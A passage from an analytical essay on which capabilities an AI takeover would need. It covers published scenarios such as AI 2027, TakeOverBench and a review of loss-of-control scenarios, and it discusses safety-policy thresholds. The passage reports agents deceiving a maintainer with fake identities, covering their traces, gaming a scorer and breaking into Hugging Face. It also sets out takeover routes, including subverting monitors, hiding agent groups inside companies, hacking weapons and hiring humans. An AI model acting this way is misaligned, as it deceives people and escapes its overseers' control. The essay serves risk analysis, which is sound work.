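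For takeover, the outcome would have to be completing a particular route, so the comparison would again be between the dates when routes become feasible. AISI's test found a jump in hacking ability in the second half of 2026. It cannot show whether persuasion or physical leverage jumped in the same months, or how far either is from the level a takeover needs.

### How close the arrivals are likely to be

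Skills that an AI can practise entirely on computers could most plausibly arrive at nearly the same time. AI improved rapidly at hacking, mathematics and experimental AI research in 2026, and in each of these an AI can often tell quickly whether it has succeeded. If one such skill trailed another by a year at the old rate of progress, doubling the rate would cut the gap to six months. Defenders in the earlier example needed 12 months, so knowing which skill would come first would be of little use to them.

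Persuasion is less certain to follow from general ability. General models keep getting better at language and reasoning, which should help, but an AI can learn whether it has changed someone's mind only from people, who respond at their own speed. Persuading a stranger in one conversation is also much easier than keeping a government's trust for years.

AI's ability to carry out long plans may also lag behind its test scores. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts with OpenAI's data on how its staff use AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of tasks AI could complete with 80% reliability grew much more slowly than the forecasts implied. Naam attributes this to benchmarks favouring tasks with clear right answers, while real work is messy. A takeover would be messier still, and people would be trying to stop it.

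Physical leverage is the most likely to arrive late. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) accepts that automating AI research could plausibly make AI far better very quickly. But how soon such an AI could build a given technology also depends on how hard that technology is to build, which hardly anyone has tried to estimate. Epoch AI cites a rare exception, Damon Binder's design for a solar power system that an economy with plenty of robot labour could double in weeks. That suggests physical growth could be very fast once the robots exist, but somebody must first build them in large numbers.

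Suppose physical leverage would come six years after intrusion at the old rate of progress, with four years of research and then two years of building robots. If AI doubled the speed of research alone, the gap would shrink to four years. If AI made research ten times as fast, the gap would still be 2.4 years, because building the robots would take just as long. Defenders who needed a year to notice and respond would have time to use the warning, unless people had already built the robots for some other purpose.

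## What published takeover scenarios require

Anyone who writes an AI takeover scenario has to decide what the AI does, in what order, and with which abilities, so published scenarios offer a rough check on the three views. Because they are imagined, they cannot show what a real AI would need. But if people who have thought hard about takeover could write plausible scenarios that used only hacking or only persuasion, that would favour the view that one strong capability is enough.

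### Forty scenarios in 130 works

The largest review of such scenarios is by Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, who searched 130 works by academics, think tanks and government agencies. They counted a passage as a scenario if it narrated the events leading to an outcome or gave a highly detailed argument for how an AI could cause it. They counted a scenario as loss of control if it fitted any of four definitions, from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a US Senate bill, the *International AI Safety Report* and the Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities. Forty scenarios met both criteria, although most of the works never used the phrase "loss of control".

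The last filter, concreteness, required an outcome specific enough for Stix and colleagues to estimate its economic cost, using either a published estimate for a similar disaster or their own rough calculation. Only 12 scenarios passed.

| Outcome | Number of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Human extinction | 4 |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| Engineered pandemic | 2 |
| Large-scale war | 1 |
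| Cybersecurity incident | 1 |
| Economic disruption | 1 |
| Human manipulation | 1 |

Stix and colleagues sorted the scenarios by how they end because they found it largely impossible to separate the mechanisms consistently. An "overwhelming number" of scenarios involved several mechanisms, often with one setting off the next. A scenario in the pandemic row might also include hacking and deception, so the rows are not rival routes.

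So published takeover scenarios seldom rely on a single mechanism. This counts against the simplest version of the one-capability view, in which an AI takes power by hacking alone. It is weaker evidence against the version that Bostrom and others defend, in which an AI uses one capability to gain others, because that would also involve several mechanisms. If an AI steals money by hacking, hires scientists and builds a weapon, the scenario contains three mechanisms even if the AI was unusually good only at hacking. To tell the views apart, we would need to know which capabilities the AI had to have at the start, and Stix and colleagues did not sort the scenarios by that.

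Eight of the 12 also stop short of takeover, ending in great damage that people can eventually contain. In *CyberChain Reaction*, by Kalra and Boudreaux, an AI locks administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl. People then take the systems offline. The AI resists and recovery is slow, but humans regain control. The AI is good at intrusion but has no way to keep people from disconnecting the machines.

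The other four scenarios end in extinction, and Stix and colleagues warn that their method may favour such endings. The harm from everyone dying is simple to calculate, so extinction scenarios pass the concreteness filter easily. The researchers suggest that it might be better to record what happens immediately before extinction, which could move some of the four into other rows.

### The requirements on TakeOverBench

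According to its description of its method, TakeOverBench started with nine dangerous capabilities from a 2023 paper by Shevlane and colleagues, then set out four takeover scenarios and linked each one to the capabilities an AI would need to carry it out.

| Scenario on TakeOverBench | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | Seven, including situational awareness, long-term planning, hacking and self-replication |
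| Persuasion and manipulation | Six, including the same four |
| Collusion between AIs in powerful positions | Situational awareness, long-term planning and political strategy |
| Self-improvement | AI development |

No capability is on all four lists, because the collusion and self-improvement lists have nothing in common. Long-term planning and situational awareness are each on three of them. An AI with situational awareness knows that it is an AI, can tell a test from real use, and knows details such as who has administrative access to its computers. TakeOverBench's scenario *AIs at powerful positions take over by colluding* concerns AIs that people have already deployed in different roles, which may be why its list leaves out hacking.

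These shared requirements could make scenarios tie, and so prevent a ranking, but only if one of the requirements arrives last. Suppose long-term planning arrives in year 9 and everything else on the lists by year 6. The weapons, persuasion and collusion scenarios would all become feasible in year 9. If hacking arrived in year 9 instead, the weapons and persuasion scenarios would tie, but collusion, which does not require hacking, would already be feasible by year 6. If all the shared capabilities arrived early, the order would depend on the requirements that the lists do not share.

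Hacking probably won't be the last capability to arrive, given how easily OpenAI's models broke into the UK government's hardest test network in late 2026. Planning is more likely to be last, because the AI might have to carry out a plan for years while people tried to stop it. But planning might not be last either, since METR found that the length of coding task AI could handle was doubling about every four months from 2024 onward. A three-way tie is therefore possible but far from certain, even if TakeOverBench's lists are roughly right.

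How much planning ability an AI needs may also depend on its other abilities. Thomas Kwa of METR, who argued for a threshold of 40 hours in the discussion of *Releasing TakeOverBench.com*, pointed out that people can't really start viable companies with plans that take only about a week of work. An AI that did something equivalent while constantly evading detection would have to exploit advantages that people lack and overcome many of AI's current weaknesses, such as being bad at dealing with adversaries. An AI that was better at hacking or at judging its opponents might manage with shorter plans, so there may be no single date on which AI becomes good enough at planning.

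Some of the requirements overlap too. In TakeOverBench's *Benchmarks*, self-replication includes breaking out of a local computer environment, exploiting gaps in monitoring, and earning money through services or attacks. Much of that is hacking, so a list that includes both self-replication and hacking may partly count one ability twice. The site uses ForecastBench, a forecasting test, to measure political strategy. Predicting an election is a different skill from winning one, so we could not conclude from a high score that the collusion scenario had become feasible.

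The self-improvement list has only one item, AI development, because the AI acquires the other capabilities after it has started. TakeOverBench's *AI takes over by self-improving* describes an AI whose repeated improvements give it autonomy, resources and influence. The min-max rule, applied to this list, would count this takeover as feasible as soon as AI became good enough at AI development, which is too early by however long the improvements take. If AI reached that level in year 2 and needed three years to acquire the rest, the takeover would become feasible in year 5.

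By year 5 the same AI might also have everything it needed for the persuasion or weapons scenario. Self-improvement would then be a faster way to meet the other routes' requirements, and asking whether it came before them would make little sense.

### The plot of *AI 2027*

A short list of requirements leaves out how an AI would use them, which a complete scenario can show. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most detailed, and was written after about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, races a Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain's AIs, from Agent-1 to Agent-5, do more and more of the company's research. The scenario has two endings, and the one in which AI takes over goes as follows.

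1. In September 2027, Agent-4 is better than any human at AI research and has goals that conflict with the company's. It conceals this while running the company's cybersecurity. Researchers find signs that it is working against them, but a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using it.
2. In November, Agent-4 completes a successor, Agent-5, which it has secretly designed to protect Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 makes sure that the committee sees only reassuring evidence, and wins more autonomy.
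3. In December, Agent-5 becomes an adviser to members of Congress, the cabinet and military leaders, and starts trading favours between them.
4. In 2028, it convinces the American military that China is building terrifying weapons. Both countries let AI run special economic zones, which by the end of the year produce a million robots a month.
5. In 2029, the American and Chinese AIs arrange a peace deal that replaces them both with a joint successor. The humans think it will serve both countries, but it inherits the goals of the two AIs.
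6. In 2030, the successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and drones hunt down the survivors.

The AI uses deception and persuasion first, and acquires large amounts of physical leverage about a year later. It hardly uses intrusion at all.

Kokotajlo and colleagues write that December 2027 was probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their future. So the takeover happens around the start of 2028, even though the chapter titled "Takeover" is the one on 2030. That is before the robots and more than two years before the deaths from biological weapons.

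### Which of the capabilities the plot needs

An AI in a takeover scenario may use a capability it doesn't need. A capability is necessary to the scenario if the AI's plan would fail without it and the AI has no substitute. It is necessary for takeover in general only if every workable route requires it, which is a much stronger claim.

| Capability | How the AI uses it in *AI 2027* | Would the plot fail without it? |
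|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | To win over the committee, politicians and generals | Yes, but ordinary skill is enough |
| Intrusion | Very little, because people give it access | Probably not, if it can still defeat the monitoring |
| Physical leverage | Through people, then robots, then weapons | Yes as regards people, less clearly as regards robots, and no as regards biological weapons |
| AI research | To build a more capable successor with compatible goals | Yes |

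Agent-5 is far better at persuasion than any human, but Kokotajlo and colleagues think the story would make sense even if it were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. They deliberately avoid having it talk people into betraying their country. Its job is fairly easy because the committee has already decided that things are probably fine and is worried about China. Without any ability to persuade or deceive, though, Agent-5 would probably lose the committee's trust and might be shut down. The scenario therefore requires persuasion, but only at a level that AI might reach years before becoming superhuman.

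In AI 2027, Agent-5 uses ordinary persuasion partly by preference. By December 2027 it could plausibly launch an open coup, but people could probably still shut it down, so it chooses to work through the existing political system. A scenario therefore shows the route its author thinks the AI would choose, and other routes may already be feasible but riskier.

The largest break-in in *AI 2027* is by Chinese spies, who steal Agent-2 from OpenBrain with the help of an insider's login. The theft keeps DeepCent close behind, and fear of DeepCent is a large part of why OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4. The AIs themselves have little need to break in. OpenBrain puts Agent-4 in charge of cybersecurity, partly because it is such a good hacker, and gives it the access it needs. By 2028, Agent-5 has completely subverted the system that monitors it, which it largely designed. This takes real skill at computer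 security, but it is more like a dishonest employee misusing access than an outside hacker breaking in.

Whether physical leverage is required depends on its form. People own and run the data centres, and in 2028 they build the factories while Agent-5 instructs them through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. The AI could not carry out its plan without these people or robots to replace them. The mass-produced robots arrive after humans have lost their last plausible chance of control, but they may still be necessary to make the AI's control last, because without them Agent-5 would have to keep humans cooperating indefinitely. Kokotajlo and colleagues do not work out how long it could have done so.

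The takeover doesn't depend on the biological weapons. By late 2029, everyone knows that the AIs would completely overpower humanity if they turned against it. The AI uses the weapons because the remaining humans are in the way of its factories. It could presumably have used its drones instead, or left people alone and still kept control.

The other ending shows that the AI's capabilities are not enough by themselves for a takeover. Kokotajlo and colleagues started it from the same point, with the same Agent-4, and asked how humans would most likely stay in control. The two endings diverge at the decision whether to keep using Agent-4. In the first ending, the vote would have gone the other way if two of the six people in the majority had switched sides. A forecaster who had correctly dated every capability in the story still could not have predicted which ending would follow.

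### The importance of AI research in the story

*AI 2027* depends more on skill at AI research than on any other capability. That skill produces Agent-4 and lets it build a successor with compatible goals and the abilities needed for the rest of the scenario. If AI research stalled in early 2027, the later chapters could not happen as written. This fits the view that general ability makes the order of persuasion, intrusion and physical leverage unimportant, since AI research delivers the first two almost together and speeds up the third.

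But Kokotajlo and colleagues built that process into the story from the beginning, by having OpenBrain concentrate on AI that can speed up AI research. So the story illustrates the view but doesn't independently support it, and evidence for the view has to come from what has happened since.

In November 2026, some of the same people published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which starts from METR's estimate of how much AI has sped up progress at Anthropic. They conclude that if METR is right, the speedup is five months ahead of the one in *AI 2027*. They now expect that unless people deliberately slow down, there will probably be AI by the end of 2027 that is so good at research that a company would rather have it than the world's best human researchers. Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress of the group, had previously given even odds of this happening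 before 2029. In *AI 2027*, it happens in August 2027.

The update makes the story's opening more credible but supports the rest much less, because the speed of AI research doesn't show whether a government committee would trust Agent-5 or how fast its factories could build robots.

People who find the opening plausible can disagree about what comes next. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who expects that AI systems produced by such a feedback loop could quickly develop new weapons and easily defeat humanity in a conflict. Agent-5, by contrast, wins by giving good advice for a year. If both are possible, persuasion and weapons are substitutes once an AI has passed through the feedback loop, but both routes first require the loop's advances in AI research.

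### Specific plots and misleading labels

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote such a specific story because they found claims about the future frustratingly vague and wanted predictions that people could check later. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that a detailed hypothesis can be valuable even if it is unlikely.

The detail also makes takeover seem to need more capabilities than it does. An AI could gain the support of powerful officials through flattery, blackmail, bribery or simply being useful. A novelist has to choose, and each choice adds a skill to the story. A reader who listed every skill in the finished story would see many apparent complements, many of which the AI could have replaced with something else.

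Published scenarios are better at showing that a capability is unnecessary for takeover than that it is necessary. One workable scenario without hacking would be enough to show that takeover does not require hacking. But even a hundred scenarios that all included persuasion would not show that persuasion is required, because somebody might think of one that works without it. Both kinds of inference depend on the scenarios being workable, which nobody can test by experiment.

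The scenarios are also not independent of one another. TakeOverBench's page on self-improvement cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and an earlier essay by Yudkowsky, and its page on collusion cites *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. If many scenarios have the AI design its own successor, that may be partly because their writers read the same books.

Labels cause the opposite mistake when they make one route look like several. *AI 2027* contains all four of TakeOverBench's scenarios. The AI improves itself, manipulates officials, colludes with a foreign AI and uses weapons of mass destruction, in that order. Someone could call this a self-improvement route because of how it begins, or a weapons route because of how it ends. A reader who saw both labels might take them for separate routes and ask which would become feasible first.

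## Whether persuasion, intrusion and physical power can replace one another

Scenario writers can give an AI whatever skill the plot requires, but a real AI that gets stuck can use only the skills it has. Two incidents in July 2026 show how AI agents (systems that work through many steps on their own) responded when stuck. Both began as hacking tests and ended with agents attacking real organisations. In one, an agent working on a technical problem tried to trick a stranger into helping.

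### Persuasion and intrusion

On 28 July, security staff at AISI, the British government's AI testing body, noticed unusual data leaving a test system. AISI had been testing seven models on a hacking challenge, in 122 runs altogether. It had given the models open internet access and switched off their developers' misuse filters to see the most they could do. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations, across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

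In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to an open-source project, where anyone can propose changes but a human maintainer decides which to accept. The agent created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. After someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity.

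Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. According to AISI, it kept looking for ways to complete a hard task, and some of them involved deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. But it behaved the same way in some runs where it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly, so the mistake can't be the whole explanation.

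The agent therefore substituted persuasion for technical skill at one step of its task. But its plan for the open-source project needed both, because the code had to work and the maintainer had to accept it.

Suppose an AI has a 90% chance of writing code that works, a 20% chance of persuading the maintainer to accept it, and a 10% chance of breaking into the maintainer's account instead. If the chances are independent and the AI can try both ways of getting the code accepted, the plan succeeds about 25% of the time. An AI with no ability to persuade would still succeed 9% of the time, so intrusion can partly replace persuasion in this plan. Nothing can replace the ability to write the code, and an AI without it would always fail.

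Each method also risks discovery. People can become suspicious and warn others. One member of the public distrusted the agent's code and opened it in a purpose-built isolated environment. Technical methods leave traces too. AISI's first clue was the agent's use of an anonymity network, and staff found the malicious code only when they investigated this.

The break-in at Hugging Face, about two weeks earlier, depended much less on people. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. Roughly 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation found a way to communicate on an improvised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They got in by technical means, after one agent found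 login credentials that somebody had left exposed on the internet.

These agents also practised deception, but they aimed it at a computer program. They had already worked out how to produce the answers to their tests. They believed, however, that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them for cheating, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. In the cases METR saw, agents that reasoned about falsifying their records always wanted to fool the scorer and never mentioned fooling people. (OpenAI hadn't actually set up the check they feared.)

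The agents also persuaded one another. One agent that coordinated much of the work appointed recruiters. They found agents with little budget left and pressed them to run experiments that might ruin those agents' own chances of passing. An AI that can recruit hundreds of other AIs needs human accomplices less for work on computers, but it would still need people or robots for physical work.

Intrusion might also replace persuasion on a much larger scale. Forethought imagines an army whose officers rely on one AI system for strategic advice. Plotters hack the system and have it tell them all at the same time that a coup has broad support and has already succeeded. Coups often work by seeming inevitable, so the plotters would not have to win over officers one by one. But the officers would have to believe the message, and the effect might not last once they talked to one another.

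Two incidents are weak evidence about takeover. AISI's 19 actions came mostly from one long effort by a single agent, so they are not 19 independent observations. Both incidents happened in tests of hacking, so intrusion was central from the start. The agents were trying to pass a test rather than gain power, and AISI is not certain when Mythos 5 understood that it was acting in the real world.

Later experiments addressed part of this uncertainty. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the test in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less pronounced behaviour in other companies' models. Anthropic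 also replayed the original run from a particular point. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

These experiments measure how readily a model deceives. A takeover would also depend on how often the deception worked, and in AISI's most serious case it failed. But AISI warns that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases, because it depended on people being vigilant.

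### People in place of robots

An AI without a body can hire people to do physical work. In February 2026, a website called RentAHuman began letting AI agents do this. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* describes an agent that was helping to run a convention, noticed that the beer was running low, and paid someone to deliver more. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that by hiring people, an agent gains their ability to drive cars, move objects and deal with others face to face.

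*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined the 303 tasks visible on the site on 20 February. About a third had come through channels meant for software, although a human could have been behind any of them. The median pay was $25 per worker. Some tasks were plainly abusive, such as those asking workers to create fraudulent accounts or impersonate someone. Workers could not reliably tell who employed them, because the site labelled 300 of the 303 advertisers as human, including every one that had used a software channel.

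Finding willing people was much easier than getting work done, at least in the site's first weeks. The 303 tasks attracted 50,953 applications, but advertisers had marked only 37 as completed, and 35 of those had no record of any worker filling a place. An AI that hires strangers must also check their work, and *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) finds no general protocol for recruiting people, paying them and verifying what they do across institutions.

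Money can replace persuasion when a task looks harmless, such as delivering beer. It works less well when the worker can see that the task is dangerous. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, observes that most physical ways of causing harm still depend on humans, and that the most dangerous actions require several people to cooperate. An AI might bribe one person with access to a weapon and still fail because a colleague refused.

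But an AI may be able to gain physical power by influencing people who already have it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests that while AIs still depended on human labour, a rogue AI could covertly influence world leaders, pay people and companies, or hack critical infrastructure. It also points out that the leader of an organisation could now do the job entirely remotely. An AI that gained a leader's authority would not need a body, as long as subordinates obeyed its orders.

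An AI might not rely on human helpers for long. If it wanted to avoid being shut down, it would have a reason to end its dependence on people, and it might keep any deal with them only until it could take over. Human helpers would then be a temporary substitute for robots, and the AI could treat them differently once robots were good enough to replace them.

### How many people an AI would still need

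An AI might need only a few human helpers to carry out a plan, but it would still depend on the far larger number of people who keep the world's computers running. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR proposed a milestone to mark the end of this dependence, a "self-sufficient" AI population that could keep making more copies of itself after every human had died. It would need robots to maintain power stations and data centres, and eventually to mine quartz, make chips and build new power plants. Intelligence alone would not be enough, because the robots would also have to be in place.

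In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, disagree about when AI will no longer need humans. Cotra thinks this will more likely than not happen within 10 years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median forecast is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10–20%.

Part of their disagreement is about robots. Cotra suspects that humanoid robots are not very useful yet mainly because the AI controlling them isn't good enough, and that the AI could improve quickly. Lee thinks their bodies aren't good enough either. Human hands are full of touch sensors, and a human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts, while a robot that needs a new elbow motor every week is not worth buying. He once visited a company whose delivery robots seemed about to become widespread. Six years later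 the company was much bigger, but its robots still weren't widespread, even though they needed no major breakthrough in hardware.

They also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know which settings stop a particular machine from failing. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on much of this knowledge by then, because automating the work is profitable, and that a sufficiently general AI could work out the rest by trial and error. She also thinks AI might bypass ordinary robots by inventing tiny self-replicating machines. Lee doubts that radically new technology would come so quickly.

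How many people an AI would need before it became self-sufficient may matter more for takeover than when it stops needing anyone. Cotra asks Lee to imagine a thousand people with no special expertise, wearing cameras and earpieces so that an AI can direct them. Lee accepts that an AI could in theory run a society this way, perhaps a decade or more before robots could do everything people do. But he thinks it would take tens of millions of people, and he hopes they would refuse.

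Cotra imagines millions of robots doing almost all the work, with a few thousand people doing the rest. Lee replies that the remaining work would be spread all over the world. If a robot at a mine in Chile can do 99% of a job, somebody still has to be there for the other 1%, and the same is true of work on telephone poles, in crawl spaces and at logging sites.

The two estimates imply very different demands on persuasion. If each person did one $25 task a day, an AI would pay $25,000 a day for a thousand workers and $250 million for ten million. It would also have to keep them from organising a strike. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI population takes tens of millions of people. She argues that once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough.

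The number of human workers does not show how much an AI would lose without them. In another essay from her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra compares what people and machines each contribute to farming by imagining farming without them. The world's farm output would fall by 100% without people, because tractors and harvesters would stand idle, and probably by well over 90% without the machines. These losses add up to far more than 100% because people and machines are complements.

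She defines "adequacy" as the first point at which machines could produce anything at all by themselves. "Parity" comes when removing the AIs would do more damage than removing the people, and "supremacy" when output would rise if the people left. Automation can reduce the number of people an AI depends on without making it any less dependent on those who remain. A factory where robots do 99% of the work could still be short of adequacy if the last 1% were essential, because its few remaining workers could stop production by walking out.

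### Robots in place of people

Robots can replace human supporters as well as workers. Forethought argues this about people who use AI to seize power. Even dictators now rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom can refuse an order. Mature democracies rarely have military coups, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. If obedient machines replaced soldiers, a plotter would no longer have to persuade soldiers to take part. After a coup, strikes would be ineffective if AI could do the strikers' jobs, and the ruler could replace even close allies with AI.

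Forethought describes four ways to get control of autonomous forces. A military might build robots that obey one person even when the orders are illegal. A developer might give the robots a secret loyalty. An attacker might hack them, or somebody might quickly build a private robot army in secret. The first three work only if the state's military has already deployed robots. An AI that couldn't persuade anyone might therefore have to wait for the military to buy robots, though Forethought expects competition between countries to push militaries to buy them.

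The argument also applies to a misaligned AI, except that the AI needs machines it controls itself rather than machines loyal to a human. Human plotters might supply these by accident. Forethought suggests that people could stage a coup with AI systems that only pretended to be loyal, and that the coup might succeed for a while before the AI seized power from them. In that case the AI would have much less persuading to do, because the plotters would already want to seize power.

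### Intrusion and physical leverage

Intrusion can give an AI physical power wherever computers control machines. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic introduced in April 2026, was the first model to break into AISI's simulation of an industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

The physical power an AI could gain by hacking depends partly on how similar the target machines are. Forethought warns that if AI from a single project designed most of a country's military systems, those systems might share so much software that a few flaws would expose most of them. An AI might then seize many weapons with little more effort than seizing one. Buying from several independent developers would make it harder for an AI to hack an existing army instead of building its own.

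Hacking machines gives an AI only the abilities those machines already have. An AI that took over a fleet of drones would still need something to charge and repair them. The owners could also cut off the electricity or fix the security flaw. Intrusion may therefore be a good substitute for owning machines during a short attack, but a poor one over the following years.

Physical presence can replace intrusion in turn. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* observes that an agent can get around its own technical limits by paying for access that depends on a person's identity. Mehta and Deshkumar found one advertiser offering $60 for help getting past a login check. An AI with access to willing people would not have to break through every digital security measure, since some people are already authorized to get in.

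### The stages of an industrial explosion

How easily people and robots can replace one another will change as robots spread. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note, describes three stages in which AI might transform physical production.

| Stage | Who or what does the physical work | Rough pace |
|---|---|---|
| AI-directed human labour | People following an AI's instructions | A one-time increase in output of about 10 times |
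| Autonomous robot factories | Robots that build more robots | The number of robots doubles in about a year at first |
| Nanotechnology | Very small machines | Doubling in days or weeks at the fastest |

The tenfold gain in the first stage comes from multiplying three guesses. Better instructions might make workers twice as productive, better management might make firms three times as productive, and twice as many people might do manual work once AI had taken over the thinking. The product is 12, which Forethought rounds to about 10. This stage could begin before robots improve, because it needs only better AI and people who will follow its advice.

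In the first stage, people become more useful to an AI attempting takeover, but the AI still depends on them. Workers who follow an AI's instructions might also be easier to misdirect, since each would see only a small part of what it was organising, but they could still stop following those instructions. In the second stage, the AI needs their cooperation less and less, and by the end robots can maintain and reproduce the whole system.

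Forethought expects robots to come later than AI that can do intellectual work, because training data for physical tasks is expensive to collect. It also expects robots to multiply more slowly. A company that has trained a powerful model can run millions of copies of it at once, but manufacturing millions of robots would take years, even with a perfect design. The world's stock of robots last doubled over six years. Forethought's estimate of a doubling time of about a year assumes that AI can already control robots as well as people control their bodies.

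The length of the second stage depends heavily on whether growth accelerates. Getting from 10,000 capable robots to 100 million takes a little over 13 doublings. At one doubling a year, that is about 13 years, within the 10 to 20 years that Lee expects between a working prototype and that many robots. But Forethought thinks the growth rate would double after every one to five doublings of the robot population, because experience makes robots cheaper. If the rate doubled after every three doublings of the population, the same increase would take less than six years. Lee would still object that nobody has a suitable prototype, so this stage has not started.

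### Seizing power and keeping it

Many of these replacements are better suited to taking power than to holding it.

| Replacement | While seizing power | While keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion for intrusion | One insider can provide access | The insider has to stay loyal |
| Intrusion for persuasion | False messages can confuse opponents for a few days | People may discover the deception |
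| People for robots | A few helpers in the right positions may be enough | Perhaps millions of workers have to go on obeying |
| Robots for people | The AI needs control of enough armed robots | Robots also have to do the maintenance |
| Hacked machines for its own | The machines have to work until opponents give up | Owners can try to disconnect or repair them |

Coefficient Giving treats self-sufficiency as a requirement for any durable takeover and credits the argument to Cotra, whose own claim in January was narrower. Like the RAND team, she thinks AIs would have to be self-sufficient before they killed everyone, but she finds it plausible that they could keep robust control of the world while still depending on people for key physical tasks.

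Cotra later described how that might happen. She was one of the investigators of the break-in at Hugging Face, and in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she judges that it was more than halfway from the cheating AI companies had disclosed six months earlier to a full takeover. She fears that a hidden group of agents could next keep running inside an AI company and compromise the systems meant to detect it. The company would go on supplying computers and training better models, which the group could recruit. As the company handed over more of its work, the agents could come to control the company and the development of later AI. By then, governments and armies might depend on AI so completely that it could seize hard power.

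In this plan, the company's staff maintain the AI's computers as long as they think they are in charge. The AI needs intrusion to stay hidden and deception to keep the staff's confidence, but it can postpone getting physical leverage of its own. Cotra expected frontier agents to be capable of beginning the plan, by setting up such a hidden group, within six months of August 2026. One reader asked how the AIs would complete the takeover, and doubted that most possible methods, such as a sudden robot coup or advanced nanotechnology, would be available that soon.

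An AI that had openly taken power could not rely on its workers' ignorance and would need another way to keep them obedient. Suppose it needs 30 million people to maintain its machines today, and automation halves that number every year. If it could keep 30,000 people working for it through persuasion, pay or threats, it could hold power after about 10 years, or after less than seven if it could keep 300,000.

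In this example, better persuasion can make up for a shortage of robots, and vice versa. Robots might help both by doing some of the work and by guarding the people who do the rest.

But if Lee is right about the last 1% of each job, the number of people needed might stop falling. If it stopped at 300,000, the AI that could control 300,000 people could still hold power in the seventh year, but the AI that could control only 30,000 could never hold power, no matter how many more robots of the same kind it built.

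## What this means for capability thresholds in AI safety policies

The leading AI companies name dangerous levels of capability in advance and plan stronger safeguards for any model that reaches one. Most of these levels are domain thresholds, each of which covers a single capability, such as hacking. If a takeover needs several capabilities, a model could cross a domain threshold years before a takeover became feasible. It could also have a dangerous combination of capabilities without crossing any threshold.

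The route described earlier becomes feasible when persuasion multiplied by intrusion reaches 24. A company with thresholds of 6 for persuasion and 8 for intrusion would do nothing about a model with levels of 5 and 7, even though their product is 35 and the route is feasible. It would act on a model with levels of 1 and 9, even though their product is only 9 and the route is not feasible.

The company could fix the first mistake by lowering its thresholds to 4 and 6, because every model below both would then have a product below 24. This would cause more false alarms, such as for a model with levels 1 and 7, whose product is only 7. So separate thresholds can protect against combinations if someone knows roughly how the capabilities combine and the company accepts the false alarms.

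### Where the thresholds came from

By December 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all published policies with capability thresholds, but none had explained how it chose them. Karnofsky (2024) tried to supply some reasons in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*. He called the thresholds "tripwires" and proposed six: two for chemical and biological weapons, two for hacking, one for persuasion and one for AI research.

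A capability qualified only if it could do enormous damage and the safeguards needed to prevent that damage were hard to put in place. Karnofsky looked for a real chance of a catastrophe costing over $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing over $10 billion. Fraud might fail this test, since banks would improve their defences after the first few incidents. He suggested measuring persuasion by how many people an AI could get to change their vote, or take some other specific action, per dollar spent.

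He also left out some capabilities because another tripwire would give early warning of them. For example, an AI that could do research in many fields might be dangerous in many ways, but he listed only research on AI itself.

### The policies in late 2026

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two capability levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first model at the Critical level for hacking. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

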